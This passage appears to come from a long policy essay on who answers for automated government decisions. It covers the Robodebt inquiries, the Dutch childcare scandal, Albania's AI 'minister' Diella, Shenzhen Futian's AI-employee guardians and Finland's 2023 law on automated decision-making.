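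DHS hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme and paid for the final report, but never took delivery. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks Malisa Golightly, a DHS deputy secretary, probably stopped the delivery because she feared the report would leak or be released under freedom of information law. The minister had already seen the same criticisms in a slide presentation, which cabinet confidentiality protected. Golightly died before the Royal Commission began, so it could not question her.

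Renée Leon, who later headed DHS, questioned the scheme's lawfulness in 2018. The Royal Commission found that her chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, dishonestly overstated the arguments in the scheme's favour. Stuart Robert, the minister in 2019, kept defending the debts in public. Bill Shorten, who became the responsible minister after the 2022 election, read out the Royal Commission's finding that Robert had cited "statistics which he knew could not be right" (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

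### What happened to them

The Royal Commission, which Labor set up after winning the 2022 election, reported in July 2023. It found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why DSS had reversed its legal position. It rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. It found that Porter could not rationally have satisfied himself that the scheme was legal, since he did not know what the cabinet proposal contained. Campbell had called the omissions from that proposal an oversight. The commission did not accept this from someone so experienced and concluded, according to InQld (2023), that she had stayed silent because she knew Morrison wanted the scheme.

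A royal commission can make findings but cannot punish anyone. The Robodebt royal commission referred officials to the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC), which polices civil servants' conduct. *Part A* of the APSC's account describes a taskforce that reconsidered the evidence independently. In September 2024 the APSC announced that 12 people had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. They included the former secretaries Campbell and Leon, who had both left the public service. Most of the code's sanctions apply only to people who still work there.

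The Royal Commission also referred six people, in a sealed chapter, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. An official inspector then found that the NACC's commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six, and a retired High Court judge reconsidered the decision not to investigate. Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner, led the investigation that followed. She held private hearings with 39 witnesses, including all six, and published her report on 11 March 2026, almost eleven years after cabinet approved the scheme.

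| Person | Post | Allegation | NACC finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, DHS | Misleading cabinet, 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading DSS officials |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, DSS | Misleading the Ombudsman, 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, DSS | Misleading the Ombudsman, 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, DHS | Withholding and distorting legal advice, 2017–18 | No corrupt conduct |
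| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, DHS | Misleading cabinet; hiding the scheme's unlawfulness | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for social services | Letting cabinet be misled, 2015 | No corrupt conduct |

Pratt, who signed to certify that DSS was content with the proposal, was not one of the six. No minister resigned over the scheme, though Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for it in parliament in June 2020.

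### Why nobody faced prosecution

Kilgour wrote that Withnell's and Wilson's conduct would have justified referring them to prosecutors if there had been enough admissible evidence. One of the possible offences, dishonestly influencing a public official, carried up to five years in prison. She made no referral because the best evidence against them was what they had told her.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) can compel people to answer even when the answer incriminates them, but Australian law bars prosecutors from using those answers against them. Withnell admitted to the NACC that he had worded the changes to suggest there would be no averaging, though he had always known there would be. Wilson accepted that she had probably left out the 2014 advice. The NACC considered that prosecutors could use Withnell's and Wilson's earlier testimony to the Royal Commission, but that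 without their later admissions to the NACC, a jury could reasonably doubt what either of them had known or intended.

The standard of proof also mattered, because Kilgour could make a finding on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Immunity did not rule out prosecution, and a case with better documents might have succeeded despite it. Withnell and Wilson had also retired, so they could no longer be dismissed. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* concludes that it is unclear what consequences they will face beyond damage to their reputations.

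Robodebt suggests that a government may have to choose between getting an official to explain a decision and punishing them for it. Many proposals for named signatories assume it can do both. Compelling officials to testify produced an explanation, but most of the criminal case was lost as a result. Officials who expect to be prosecuted, however, have good reason to say nothing.

### May a minister rely on the department's advice?

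Kilgour cleared Morrison because she found he was entitled to rely on what his officials had certified. She reasoned that departments often disagreed about a proposal early on and settled their differences later, so a minister would not be surprised if a legal objection disappeared. The February minute only allowed work to continue, while the final proposal carried what she called a warranty from the two secretaries that they had identified and explained every issue. Morrison was not a lawyer, and he had little time, since the committee met for four to six hours at a stretch over the six to eight weeks before the budget. Its members worked from summaries by the Department of Finance and seldom opened the attached proposals.

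Her account of how ministers used these documents rests largely on Morrison's evidence, though nobody contradicted it. The account is disturbing because the secretaries' signatures allowed ministers to leave the proposals unread, which made a false certificate more dangerous than no certificate.

The two inquiries disagree most about what would have happened if Morrison had asked why DSS had changed its mind. The Royal Commission thought Wilson would have told him that DHS had dropped averaging. Since it also found that Morrison knew the scheme depended on averaging, that answer should have exposed the contradiction. Kilgour thought Pratt would have asked Wilson, who would have checked with one of the officials DHS had persuaded. Morrison would then have heard that DSS understood the scheme better and no longer saw a need for legislation, and he could have accepted this without fault. Nobody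 can settle the question now, but Kilgour's account depends on everyone in the chain repeating a legal view that no independent lawyer had tested.

Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, treats Kilgour's report as a vindication. He has some justification, because she also found that DHS had long used averaging as a last resort, which supports part of the evidence the Royal Commission had called untrue. But she was deciding whether he had been dishonest, and she accepted that he may have been answerable to cabinet for his department's failings even if he was not personally at fault, as the British convention also holds.

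If everyone who relied on a subordinate is excused, blame moves down the hierarchy until it reaches someone who lied. Ministers relied on secretaries and secretaries relied on their staff, so the only findings of corruption concern two officials whom few Australians had heard of. Monash Lens objects that this leaves ministers with plausible deniability, since they can always say that nobody advised them. I think reliance is a good defence against a charge of dishonesty but a weaker one against a charge of incompetence. A minister cannot check 51 legal opinions, but can insist that a department explain in writing why it has withdrawn a written objection.

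### The Dutch cabinet resigned

The Netherlands had a similar scandal with a very different political result. Its tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and pursued suspected fraud harshly, demanding back a whole year's payments over small paperwork mistakes. Families could owe tens of thousands of euros. A risk-scoring system that disproportionately flagged people with dual nationality selected many of the cases, but the demands were so harsh because of how officials and courts interpreted the law.

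In December 2020 *Unprecedented Injustice*, a Dutch parliamentary committee's report, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Eric Wiebes, a former junior minister for tax, left office immediately. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, had resigned as Labour Party leader the day before.

The resignation acknowledged that the government as a whole had wronged these families, and it came before an election, while the people responsible still held power. But most of them lost little by resigning. Elections were already due in March, and the cabinet stayed on as caretaker. Rutte's party came first and he led the next cabinet too. The government had promised affected parents €30,000 each before it resigned, and many then waited years for officials to settle their claims. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation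 into the tax authority.

In Australia, the public learned in detail who had written what, but no minister gave up their post. In the Netherlands, the whole cabinet resigned, which did not show which minister should have noticed the problem. Refunds and compensation, rather than either of these outcomes, repaired families' finances, and they depended on the state admitting that the debts were wrong.

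### Would one liable signatory have stopped Robodebt?

There is a good case that a named signatory would have stopped Robodebt early. The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed the scheme and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law, so each could treat legality as partly the other's responsibility. Kilgour found that the DHS branch that proposed the scheme was profoundly ignorant of social security law and had not properly involved the department's own lawyers. Someone who had to certify that the debts were lawful, and who stood to lose money or a career if they were not, would have had a strong reason to get outside legal advice, and would not have needed technical expertise to do so. The scheme stopped within about two months of the Solicitor-General's clear advice in 2019, and Kilgour thinks independent advice in 2015 would very likely have had a similar effect.

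A signatory personally liable for every wrong debt would also have struggled to ignore the pilot's forecast that 60 per cent of reviews would go wrong, but officials whose managers judged them on reviews and savings could call the pilot a success.

One argument against liable signatories is that Robodebt already had signatories. Two secretaries had signed off the proposal, and the criminal law and the code of conduct already covered lying to colleagues. None of that stopped Withnell. A liable signatory would have received the same doctored draft, and Pratt's sign-off was only as reliable as what his staff told him. The penalties also came too late to influence anybody, since the first code findings came nine years after the proposal.

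Liability might have made things worse. Much of the worst behaviour came after 2015, when officials were protecting themselves. Kilgour described Golightly as obsessed with avoiding criticism, and the Royal Commission found that Musolino held back legal advice because she knew her superiors did not want it. A fine or a prison term would give the people around the signatory more reason to hide a problem, and the signatory more reason not to ask about one.

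I doubt that liability alone would have stopped Robodebt. Requiring the signatory to attach an independent legal opinion as well probably would have, because other people could then have read the opinion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended part of this. It said every cabinet proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that point, and record whether the government's own solicitor agrees. But under that wording, a department that never asks for advice has nothing to attach. Kilgour suggested a stricter rule, under which an independent lawyer must confirm in writing that such a scheme complies with the law before ministers consider it, though she thought the Royal Commission's measures sufficient.

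The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a body that could audit automated systems, and wanted agencies to publish the systems' rules so that outside experts could check them. It did not propose a single named owner for automated systems. Australia has since required a named owner for each government use of AI, but a program like Robodebt's, which divided a year's pay by 26, may not count as AI.

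When a British minister overrules an accounting officer's objection, both positions stay on file and go to the auditor. That protection would have mattered more in Robodebt than a heavier penalty. DSS did object to the scheme, in legal advice and in the minute that Morrison signed. If a named official had been required to write down the reason for withdrawing that objection and send it to the auditor, Withnell would have had to deceive several more people, and the Ombudsman would have known in 2017 which document to ask for.

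## Albania and Shenzhen: one named human for an AI minister and for AI clerks

Robodebt's signatories certified a proposal, but nobody was assigned responsibility for the software once it was running. Albania and Futian, a district of the Chinese city of Shenzhen, have each assigned that responsibility, at opposite ends of the hierarchy. In Albania the prime minister is responsible for an AI system he presented as a minister. In Futian every AI "employee" has a guardian, a member of staff in the office that uses it, who is responsible if it goes wrong.

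### From chatbot to "minister"

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians obtain official documents. The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's computer systems, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join his fourth-term cabinet. bne IntelliNews reported in *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) that Diella would oversee all public procurement, meaning the contracts under which private firms build roads or supply hospitals.

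Rama's promise of tenders free of corruption had an understandable appeal. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that several former ministers were in prison or on trial, a mayor of Tirana was in jail on corruption charges, and a former deputy prime minister was on the run. Rama later called Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is difficult, and said that technology has no friends and fears no reprisals. That is a reasonable argument for using software to check bids, but the people who configure it and choose its data have the same family ties as anyone else.

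### What the decree says

President Bajram Begaj gave Rama a responsibility for Diella but did not appoint Diella to any post. All sixteen ministers on his list were people. Reports disagree about which decree gave Rama this responsibility. Tirana Times cites Article 3 of the decree that appointed Rama, while DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) cites Article 2 of the decree that approved the cabinet three days later.

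In its petition to the Constitutional Court, the opposition had to identify the exact words it wanted the judges to strike out, and Radio Nacional's *Sot mblidhet Gjykata Kushtetuese për Diellën* gives the references. The clause is Article 2 of decree 331 of 12 September 2025, which appointed Rama, and it appears again as the second sentence of Article 1, point 1, of decree 333 of 15 September, which appointed the cabinet. In the translation by AI World, a website that follows AI policy, the prime minister exercises "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning of the Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence". Some English versions, including the government's own, have "Ministry" instead of "Minister", which would be legally different, since a ministry is a body with staff and a budget.

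The clause makes Rama responsible for the system's existence and for whether it works. It does not mention the system's decisions, whom he must answer to, or what happens if the system fails. A prime minister already answers for the whole government, so the clause adds little, except that Rama cannot claim one of his ministers was responsible for Diella.

### Must a minister be a human being?

Critics immediately objected that a minister must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other entity. DW cites Article 100 of the constitution for this requirement. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the word "minister" is inseparable from a physical person, because a minister is accountable to citizens and an algorithm cannot be. Rama responded on 18 September by having a video of the avatar played in parliament. Its script declared Diella "constitutional", and opposition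 members walked out.

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party then asked the Constitutional Court to annul both clauses. They argued that the president had invented a new ministerial structure, that he had given Rama a responsibility that is not in the constitution, and that Diella did not meet the conditions for a minister. The court heard the case in May 2026, rejected it by a majority on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November.

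Most of those reasons concern what the court may review. It can test general rules against the constitution, but these clauses were not general rules because they addressed one individual, Rama. The complaint that the president had intruded on the powers of others might have qualified as a dispute between institutions, but the court held that the 39 members could not bring one because they had not shown that he had taken any of their own powers.

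The court answered the natural-person objection by reasoning that the decrees had never made Diella a member of the cabinet. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judgment, which describes Diella as a program that has no legal capacity, cannot act independently, and is not subject to the rules on who may be a minister. Nor is Diella a ministry, since it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the clauses down.

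According to ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, the court rejected the opposition's request because of the limits of its own jurisdiction, and did not confirm that the arrangement is constitutional. It accepted much of what the opposition had said about Diella. Legally, Albania has no AI minister, and Diella is software for which the prime minister is responsible.

The judges also set out the general principle that no technological tool can create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official. According to 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën* (2026), responsibility for anything done through AI therefore stays with the official or body that holds the legal power. On that reasoning, a firm that lost a contract because of Diella's analysis would bring its complaint against the public body that awarded the contract, and the clause about Rama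 would not help it.

### What Diella has done, and what has become of it

In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella had a real part in any decision. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW that it was "just a chatbot" and that nobody outside knew what data it relied on or who maintained it. The government's page about Diella, which Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reproduced at the time of the May hearing, listed 972,000 interactions up to September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing its digital stamp, which is help-desk work. The Constitutional Court described Diella as a tool for processing tender data faster, which would be a supporting role. None of these accounts describes it awarding or blocking a contract.

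The stamp is the nearest thing Diella has to a signature. It can show that a certificate came from the e-Albania platform, but it does not identify anyone the holder can question if the certificate is wrong. The name of the office that keeps the underlying record would be more useful for that.

Diella is also the subject of a lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice it uses. Bisha had agreed to their use for the e-Albania assistant and learned from a broadcast that they were being used for a cabinet minister. She is seeking €1 million from the cabinet, the prime minister, the agency that built the system and a private company involved in the project. In early 2026 a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let her main claim go ahead, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). A government spokeswoman called the suit nonsense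 and welcomed the chance to settle the question in court. Bisha could easily identify people to sue, but she had a contract and could see her own face on the screen. A bidder who suspected that Diella had marked down its offer would have no such contract or visible evidence.

In September 2026, a year after the announcement, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) carried a wire report saying the agency that built Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, had already called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, an unproven accusation. The reported suspicion concerns people at the agency, not anything the software did. It still damages the original idea, because an incorruptible evaluator is only as good as the people who maintain it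 and feed it data.

Eight days after that report, Rama defended Diella at the United Nations General Assembly. He said that no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility, and that every decision with public impact must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and "a name that can be called to answer", according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). His argument is close to the case for named signatories, and he is the best-known example of one.

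### Guardians for machines in Futian

Futian adopted its rules in September 2024, before it had most of the systems the rules now govern. The district's personnel office handled the draft, which referred to "intelligent robot employees". The final interim rules call them "government auxiliary intelligent robots", although the publicity still calls them employees. In February 2025 the district introduced 70 of them, running on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Human Resources Online's *Shenzhen Futian launches its first cohort of 70 DeepSeek-powered AI 'employees'* reports that they covered eleven categories of work, including document processing and emergency management, with a claimed error rate below 5 per cent.

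At the time of the launch, an official at the district's data bureau said that the department using an AI employee designates its guardian, who guides its work and is responsible if it causes a problem. The district's word for guardian, *jianhuren*, is the ordinary Chinese term for the guardian of a child. China's Civil Code makes a child's guardian liable for harm the child does to others, but the liability can be reduced if the guardian supervised the child properly. Futian may have meant the word only as a metaphor. If it meant more, the reduction would matter most, because it would give staff a reason to supervise well and a defence if they had.

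China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) describes the guardian's duty as overseeing the system's safe use and verifying its results. Futian District Human Resources Bureau gave more detail in its replies to three members of the public who had commented on the draft rules. The replies, published in *福田区人力资源局关于《福田区智能机器人雇员管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》意见征集的情况反馈表*, list requirements for departments and guardians on data handling, emergency response, source code and security training. One commenter worried about robots getting out of control. The bureau promised to strictly confine each robot to a preset range of operations, monitor for abnormal behaviour, and have an emergency procedure that could stop the service or switch it to a safe mode.

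Those replies mention no penalty for a guardian who fails and set no limit on how many systems one guardian may oversee. Accounts of the final rules don't make clear whether there is such a limit either. The data bureau's official said that every AI employee has a guardian, while China Daily writes that each department must assign a staff member to oversee "the system". Both would be true if one person were guardian for every system in the department. It is unclear whether Futian has ever disciplined a guardian, or what the punishment would be.

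The number of systems each guardian supervises matters because checking their work takes time. Suppose an AI employee drafts 200 documents a day and makes a mistake in eight of them, or 4 per cent, which is within the claimed rate. To find all eight, the guardian has to read all 200. A guardian with three such systems would have to read 600. The guardian will probably read only a sample, and will then be responsible for mistakes in documents that no human has seen.

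The second version, which the district released in March 2026, makes checking harder still. *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026) describes a change from a question-and-answer assistant to an autonomous executor that breaks a task into steps, schedules them and corrects its own errors. China Daily reports that staff in the office that handles residents' complaints used to spend between two weeks and a month on each area of public welfare, sorting work orders by hand, analysing them and tracing the causes of problems. Now one command produces the analysis and suggested improvements. A guardian can check a drafted letter by reading it, but checking a conclusion drawn from thousands of complaints would mean repeating much of the work that the software replaced.

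The contractor that developed the system, Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, says it built the system on only nine core tools to make it easier to control. It also advertises that the software learns from use and adapts to new tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the personnel office's earlier promise of a preset range of operations. The guardians still work under rules written for 2024 systems.

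### Who has control, and who would take the blame

Rama could shut Diella down, replace the head of the agency or order the agency to publish the code, and no official in Albania could overrule him. But he cannot know what the platform did with any particular bid. The agency and its suppliers control it day to day. Tirana Times reports that local media also link the project to the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments and has presented "Diella 2.0" as part of its own work.

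A Futian guardian is in nearly the reverse position. The guardian sees what the system produces and may be the first to notice a fault, but did not choose the model and cannot rewrite it. Under the scheme the personnel office described, the department regularly assesses each robot and uses the results to decide whether to keep it. The replies do not make clear who may trigger the emergency stop. Refusing would also go against official enthusiasm for AI. According to the Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a briefing for Hong Kong legislators, Shenzhen's policy is to spend up to 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) a year on opening up uses for AI, including in public services. A guardian who switched off a prominent example of that policy would need a very good reason and a superior's support.

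Still, guardians are close enough to the work to catch errors, unlike a prime minister, and having to name one makes a department think about who understands the system. A guardian who oversaw only one system, with enough time and the authority to stop it, would be a better safeguard than anything in Albania's decree. Without those conditions, the guardian could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a machine that other people designed, bought and promoted.

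Rama runs much less risk. Voters cannot judge Diella separately from taxes, roads and EU membership, and British experience suggests that heads of government rarely resign over a department's failure. One Facebook user quoted by Tirana Times predicted that the stealing would continue and "the blame will go to Diella". The Constitutional Court has ruled out blaming Diella, at least in law, because software cannot hold responsibility. The blame is more likely to fall on the agency, already under investigation, or the officials who sign the contracts.

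Rama faces scrutiny from parliament, the press and the courts, although opposition members could not get a ruling on whether his arrangement is lawful. A guardian in Shenzhen answers to superiors in the same district government. The personnel office's replies do not give residents the guardian's name or a right to an explanation, so a resident who receives a wrong decision may never learn that anyone was responsible for the AI that helped make it.

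Futian could improve its scheme with a small change: letting a guardian suspend a system without permission and requiring the head of the department to sign, with reasons, before it restarts. The guardian would then be responsible for failing to raise the alarm, and the head for ignoring it. Albania needs to name an official much more junior than Rama. If Diella begins to score bids, the official who accepts or rejects each score should have to record why, so that a losing bidder can question someone who read the bid.

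## Finland: personal liability of officials meets automatic tax decisions

Finland's constitution makes officials personally answerable for what they decide, so the country could hardly avoid the question of who answers for decisions made by software. Albania made its prime minister responsible for an AI system, and Futian makes a member of staff responsible for each of its AI systems. Finland's government once proposed a level in between, with the head of an agency answering personally for every decision the agency's software issued. A parliamentary committee rejected this as artificial. Parliament later passed a law, in force since 1 May 2023, that spreads responsibility among the officials who approve a system's rules, test it and deal with its mistakes.

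### Section 118

Under section 118 of the constitution, civil servants are responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone who suffers a loss or a violation of rights through an official's unlawful act or omission can demand that the official be punished and claim damages from the official or the public body. Unlike the British convention, which concerns ministers, section 118 applies to the caseworker who decides an application.

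Board members are also responsible for the decisions they supported. A rapporteur, the official who prepares a case and presents it to the decision-maker, is equally responsible for the result unless he or she objected. The objection serves much the same purpose as a British accounting officer's request for a ministerial direction.

According to Markku Suksi, a Finnish legal scholar, when software issues the decision there is no deciding official or rapporteur, and a court cannot convict a program. The citizen can still claim damages from the state or the municipality, and officials are still responsible for what they vote for on boards, but boards seldom make the kind of decision that authorities automate. Suksi concedes that people rarely use section 118 against an official, and he thinks its main value is preventive.

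He also describes the case of a man who was refused a tax deduction because of a software fault. In 2015 the Social Insurance Institution, which pays student benefits, automatically calculated how long the man had been studying, a figure that counted towards the deduction. The system ignored his absence for compulsory military service and sent the result electronically to the tax authority, whose own system then refused the deduction. Nobody had told him that a computer would make the first decision. When he noticed the problem years later, the institution struggled to explain it, and traced the fault to its software only after he applied again. In May 2019 an official signed a corrected decision that neither mentioned nor explained the earlier error. From his phone calls with officials, the man gathered that the same fault had affected many other people.

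### Why the committee rejected a single liable official

Finland's Constitutional Law Committee, made up of MPs, checks bills against the constitution before parliament votes on them. In 2018 it examined a bill that would have let the Immigration Service decide some cases automatically. The government argued that the bill already satisfied section 118 of the constitution, because the experts who set the system's rules, and had the real power to change them, were officials working under the usual liability. The committee answered that such indirect responsibility for a decision was not enough, according to an expert's statement to the Finnish parliament (Eduskunta, 2019).

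The government tried again in 2019 with a new clause, reproduced in another expert's statement to Eduskunta (2019). The clause allowed automatic decisions where the law let the agency decide without first hearing the person concerned, required the agency to publish the algorithm, and gave the person a right to a separate explanation of it. It also made the agency's director general answerable for the decisions. This was close to the proposal for a named human signatory, since one identifiable person would have been liable for every decision.

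The committee rejected that too, finding the arrangement formal and artificial (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, 2025). Section 118 ties liability to what an official does, and the director general would have done nothing in the individual cases. The committee wanted careful supervision of automated decisions and a way, in the last resort, to connect them to officials who were liable for them. Parliament could not pass the clause as an ordinary law. The committee also pressed for general rules on automation instead of a separate clause for each agency.

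British law accepts a similar fiction without difficulty, because the Carltona principle treats an official's decision as the minister's own. The fiction is much easier to defend in Britain because the penalty is political. A British minister risks criticism in parliament, while a Finnish director general could have faced a criminal complaint over a decision they had never seen.

### What the tax authority had done

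The tax authority had automated much of its work without waiting for a law, through internal decisions that the public could not easily see. Its system processed electronic tax returns, sent some taxpayers requests for more information and then issued tax decisions automatically. Some of its errors affected thousands of taxpayers.

Complaints about it went to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises the legality of what public authorities do. Maija Sakslin, the Deputy Ombudsman responsible for tax, issued three decisions in November 2019. She found that the automated procedure did not comply with five parts of the constitution:

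- section 2(3), under which public power must have a basis in law;
- section 21, on good administration, which includes the right to be heard and to receive reasons;
- section 80, which requires an act of parliament to set out people's rights and duties;
- section 81(1), on the legal protection of taxpayers;
- section 118, on the responsibility of officials.

Besides her constitutional objections, she criticized the tax authority for not explaining its decisions adequately and for neglecting its duty to advise people. When taxpayers had sent in the extra information the authority asked for, she could not tell how the system had taken it into account.

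The authority's internal rules gave each process a named "owner", who decided on working methods, the division of work, planning, development and follow-up across the country. Sakslin found these rules too general to establish who would be criminally liable for an automated decision, or for what. Criminal liability requires the breach of a defined duty, and being in general charge of a process does not create one. Australia's register of accountable use case owners might well also be too general to establish criminal liability.

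In *Lausunto* (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, 2022), a statement on the draft law, the Deputy Ombudsman recalled finding it regrettable that the authority had automated so widely without a proper legal study.

### The 2023 law, step by step

Parliament adopted the law in February 2023, and its full text is in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*. It changed two main statutes, one on administrative procedure and one on how public bodies manage information. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects, but one of its exceptions allows such decisions if national law authorises them and provides safeguards. The Finnish law provided that authorisation and those safeguards.

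An authority may automate a case if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official or other case handler has already assessed the points that do. For example, software could calculate a benefit after a caseworker had judged whether the applicant had a good reason for missing a deadline.

1. **Write the rules.** A human being must write, in advance, the rules that the software follows, and must base them on the applicable law.
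2. **Document and approve them.** The documents must show how the procedure avoids discrimination, how it investigates a case and hears the person, and how it gives reasons. Each document carries the date of approval and the approver, whose job is to check that the contents are lawful. The authority must also record which people are responsible for which duties.
3. **Test the system.** Before launch and after any change, the authority checks that the software does what the documents describe. It names a person responsible for this quality assurance.
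4. **Decide to deploy it.** The authority makes a formal deployment decision giving its reasons and the provisions it applied, the documents it relied on, the planned starting date and who made the decision. It publishes this on its website. A change that reopens the question of whether the conditions are met needs a new decision.
5. **Monitor and correct.** The authority checks the quality and accuracy of the decisions, and must act without delay on any error that could affect an outcome. It records the error, its effects and what it did about them, and names a person responsible for monitoring and for handling errors.

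The authority must be able to show, for at least five years, which rules decided a case and at what points a human took part. Such a record could have helped the Social Insurance Institution when the former student asked what had gone wrong.

Approval therefore applies to the system, but the law divides it into several tasks, with a person expected to answer for each. Unlike Canada, Finland does not grade the approval by how much harm a system could do. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, the government wanted the documents partly to protect officials, who should not have to guess which legal duties are theirs. Public employees who are not civil servants, including many who maintain the software, carry the same criminal liability when they perform these tasks, except that a court cannot remove them from office.

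Two weaknesses remain. The duty to correct errors falls on the authority, and the law gives the named error-handler no express power to switch the system off. Like a guardian in Futian, that person could be answerable for a fault without the power to stop it. The provision on employees covers only staff of public bodies, so it does not by itself reach a programmer who works for a software supplier.

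### The citizen's route to a human

The authority must state in each automated decision that a computer made it and where to find the decision to deploy the system. A private individual must be able to request a free review of every part of the automated decision, and the authority may not automate that review. After the review, the individual can go to an administrative court. The authority can skip the review stage only when it has granted the person's request and nobody else is affected.

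Finnish administrative decisions normally name someone the recipient can contact for more information. The new law drops this requirement for automated decisions, although recipients can find out who approved the system's deployment. Mäntylä and colleagues also note that tax law contains limited exceptions to the ban on automated review, one of the main safeguards. The government had sent Eduskunta a separate bill to let the tax authority, whose practices did most to expose the problem, decide some review requests automatically.

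The law also depends on authorities recognising which cases need individual consideration. Mäntylä and colleagues point out that this is itself a judgement, and that the people who select and word the rules make choices that look technical. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, could have passed as simple arithmetic, because dividing a year's pay by 26 needs no discretion, but deciding that the result proves what someone earned in a particular fortnight does. Under the Finnish procedure, somebody would at least have had to approve that rule as lawful and document how the scheme investigated each case, and the authority would have had to publish its reasons for using the rule. But the approver works for the same authority and need not seek independent advice, so a department determined to go ahead could still find someone willing to approve the rule.

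### Self-learning systems

Finland does not allow self-learning systems to issue decisions on their own, because no human has written their rules in advance. Like Finland, Germany limits full automation to cases without discretion, but Mäntylä and colleagues report that a German system may learn from data within that limit. Suksi notes that Finnish authorities can still use machine learning to support an official. A learning system could apparently advise the official on the one point that needs judgement, and ordinary software would then issue the decision. If the official always followed the advice, the requirement for human judgement would become a formality.

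Suksi had argued for the ban before the law existed. His main reason is that a learning system predicts a decision from earlier ones, whereas an authority has to apply the law. If parliament changes a benefit rule, programmers can change a rule-based system on the day the amendment takes effect. A learning system would keep basing its predictions on the old cases until it had been trained on enough new ones. It would also be poor at giving reasons that refer to the law. He acknowledges research suggesting that designers could make AI explain its decisions as well as the law now requires humans to explain theirs, and he would lift the ban once somebody had shown that the problems were solved.

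### Does liability make officials hide mistakes?

Suksi argues more broadly that both the people who develop government software and those who run it must be legally answerable for its decisions. Only a small proportion of administrative decisions reach a court, so most people depend on the authority getting the decision right the first time. When caseworkers decide, procedural law governs their conduct and they are liable for breaking it. If software replaces them and nobody writes equivalent rules for its designers, an authority's internal choice to automate sets aside much of the law on fair procedure. He therefore proposed that a civil servant should always be designated as responsible for each system under administrative, criminal and tort law.

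Hirvonen, another legal scholar, tests this approach against research on accidents. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that prosecuting people for honest errors makes activities less safe, because it teaches an organisation little and encourages staff to keep quiet. Prosecution also tends to blame one or two people for an accident that had many causes. A study of British train companies found that a culture of blame made frontline staff reluctant to report problems to their superiors, and that they overwhelmingly wanted a confidential reporting system. To encourage reporting, European aviation law protects people who report safety problems, unless they acted wilfully or seriously disregarded an obvious risk.

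Hirvonen worries that Finnish officials who could face criminal charges over an automated system will not talk openly about mistakes and near misses. She does not conclude that they should be exempt from liability. She thinks clear duties protect officials from unfair blame, and that the Finnish approach is compatible with the safety research so long as only serious misconduct is punished. She also cautions that government differs from aviation because someone must answer for the exercise of public power. She thinks liability may be mostly symbolic anyway, since so many people and data sources contribute to a system that it will be hard to prove who caused the harm.

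Robodebt partly supports her worry, since officials there concealed legal advice and criticism. But they mostly seem to have feared embarrassment and their superiors' displeasure, so milder penalties might not have made them more candid. The train study and the aviation rules also concern staff who usually want to avoid accidents as much as the public does. A tax authority may be less eager to find errors that would require it to refund money.

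Finland could do more to accommodate both scholars' views. The new rules require an authority to record errors but do not protect officials who report their own. Nor do they require the authority to publish its errors or tell other agencies about them, though Hirvonen regards shared lessons as one of the main things the law could promote.

### Since the transition ended

Under *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), authorities had 18 months from 1 May 2023 to bring systems already in use into compliance. To keep using them, they had to approve the required documents and make a deployment decision by the start of November 2024.

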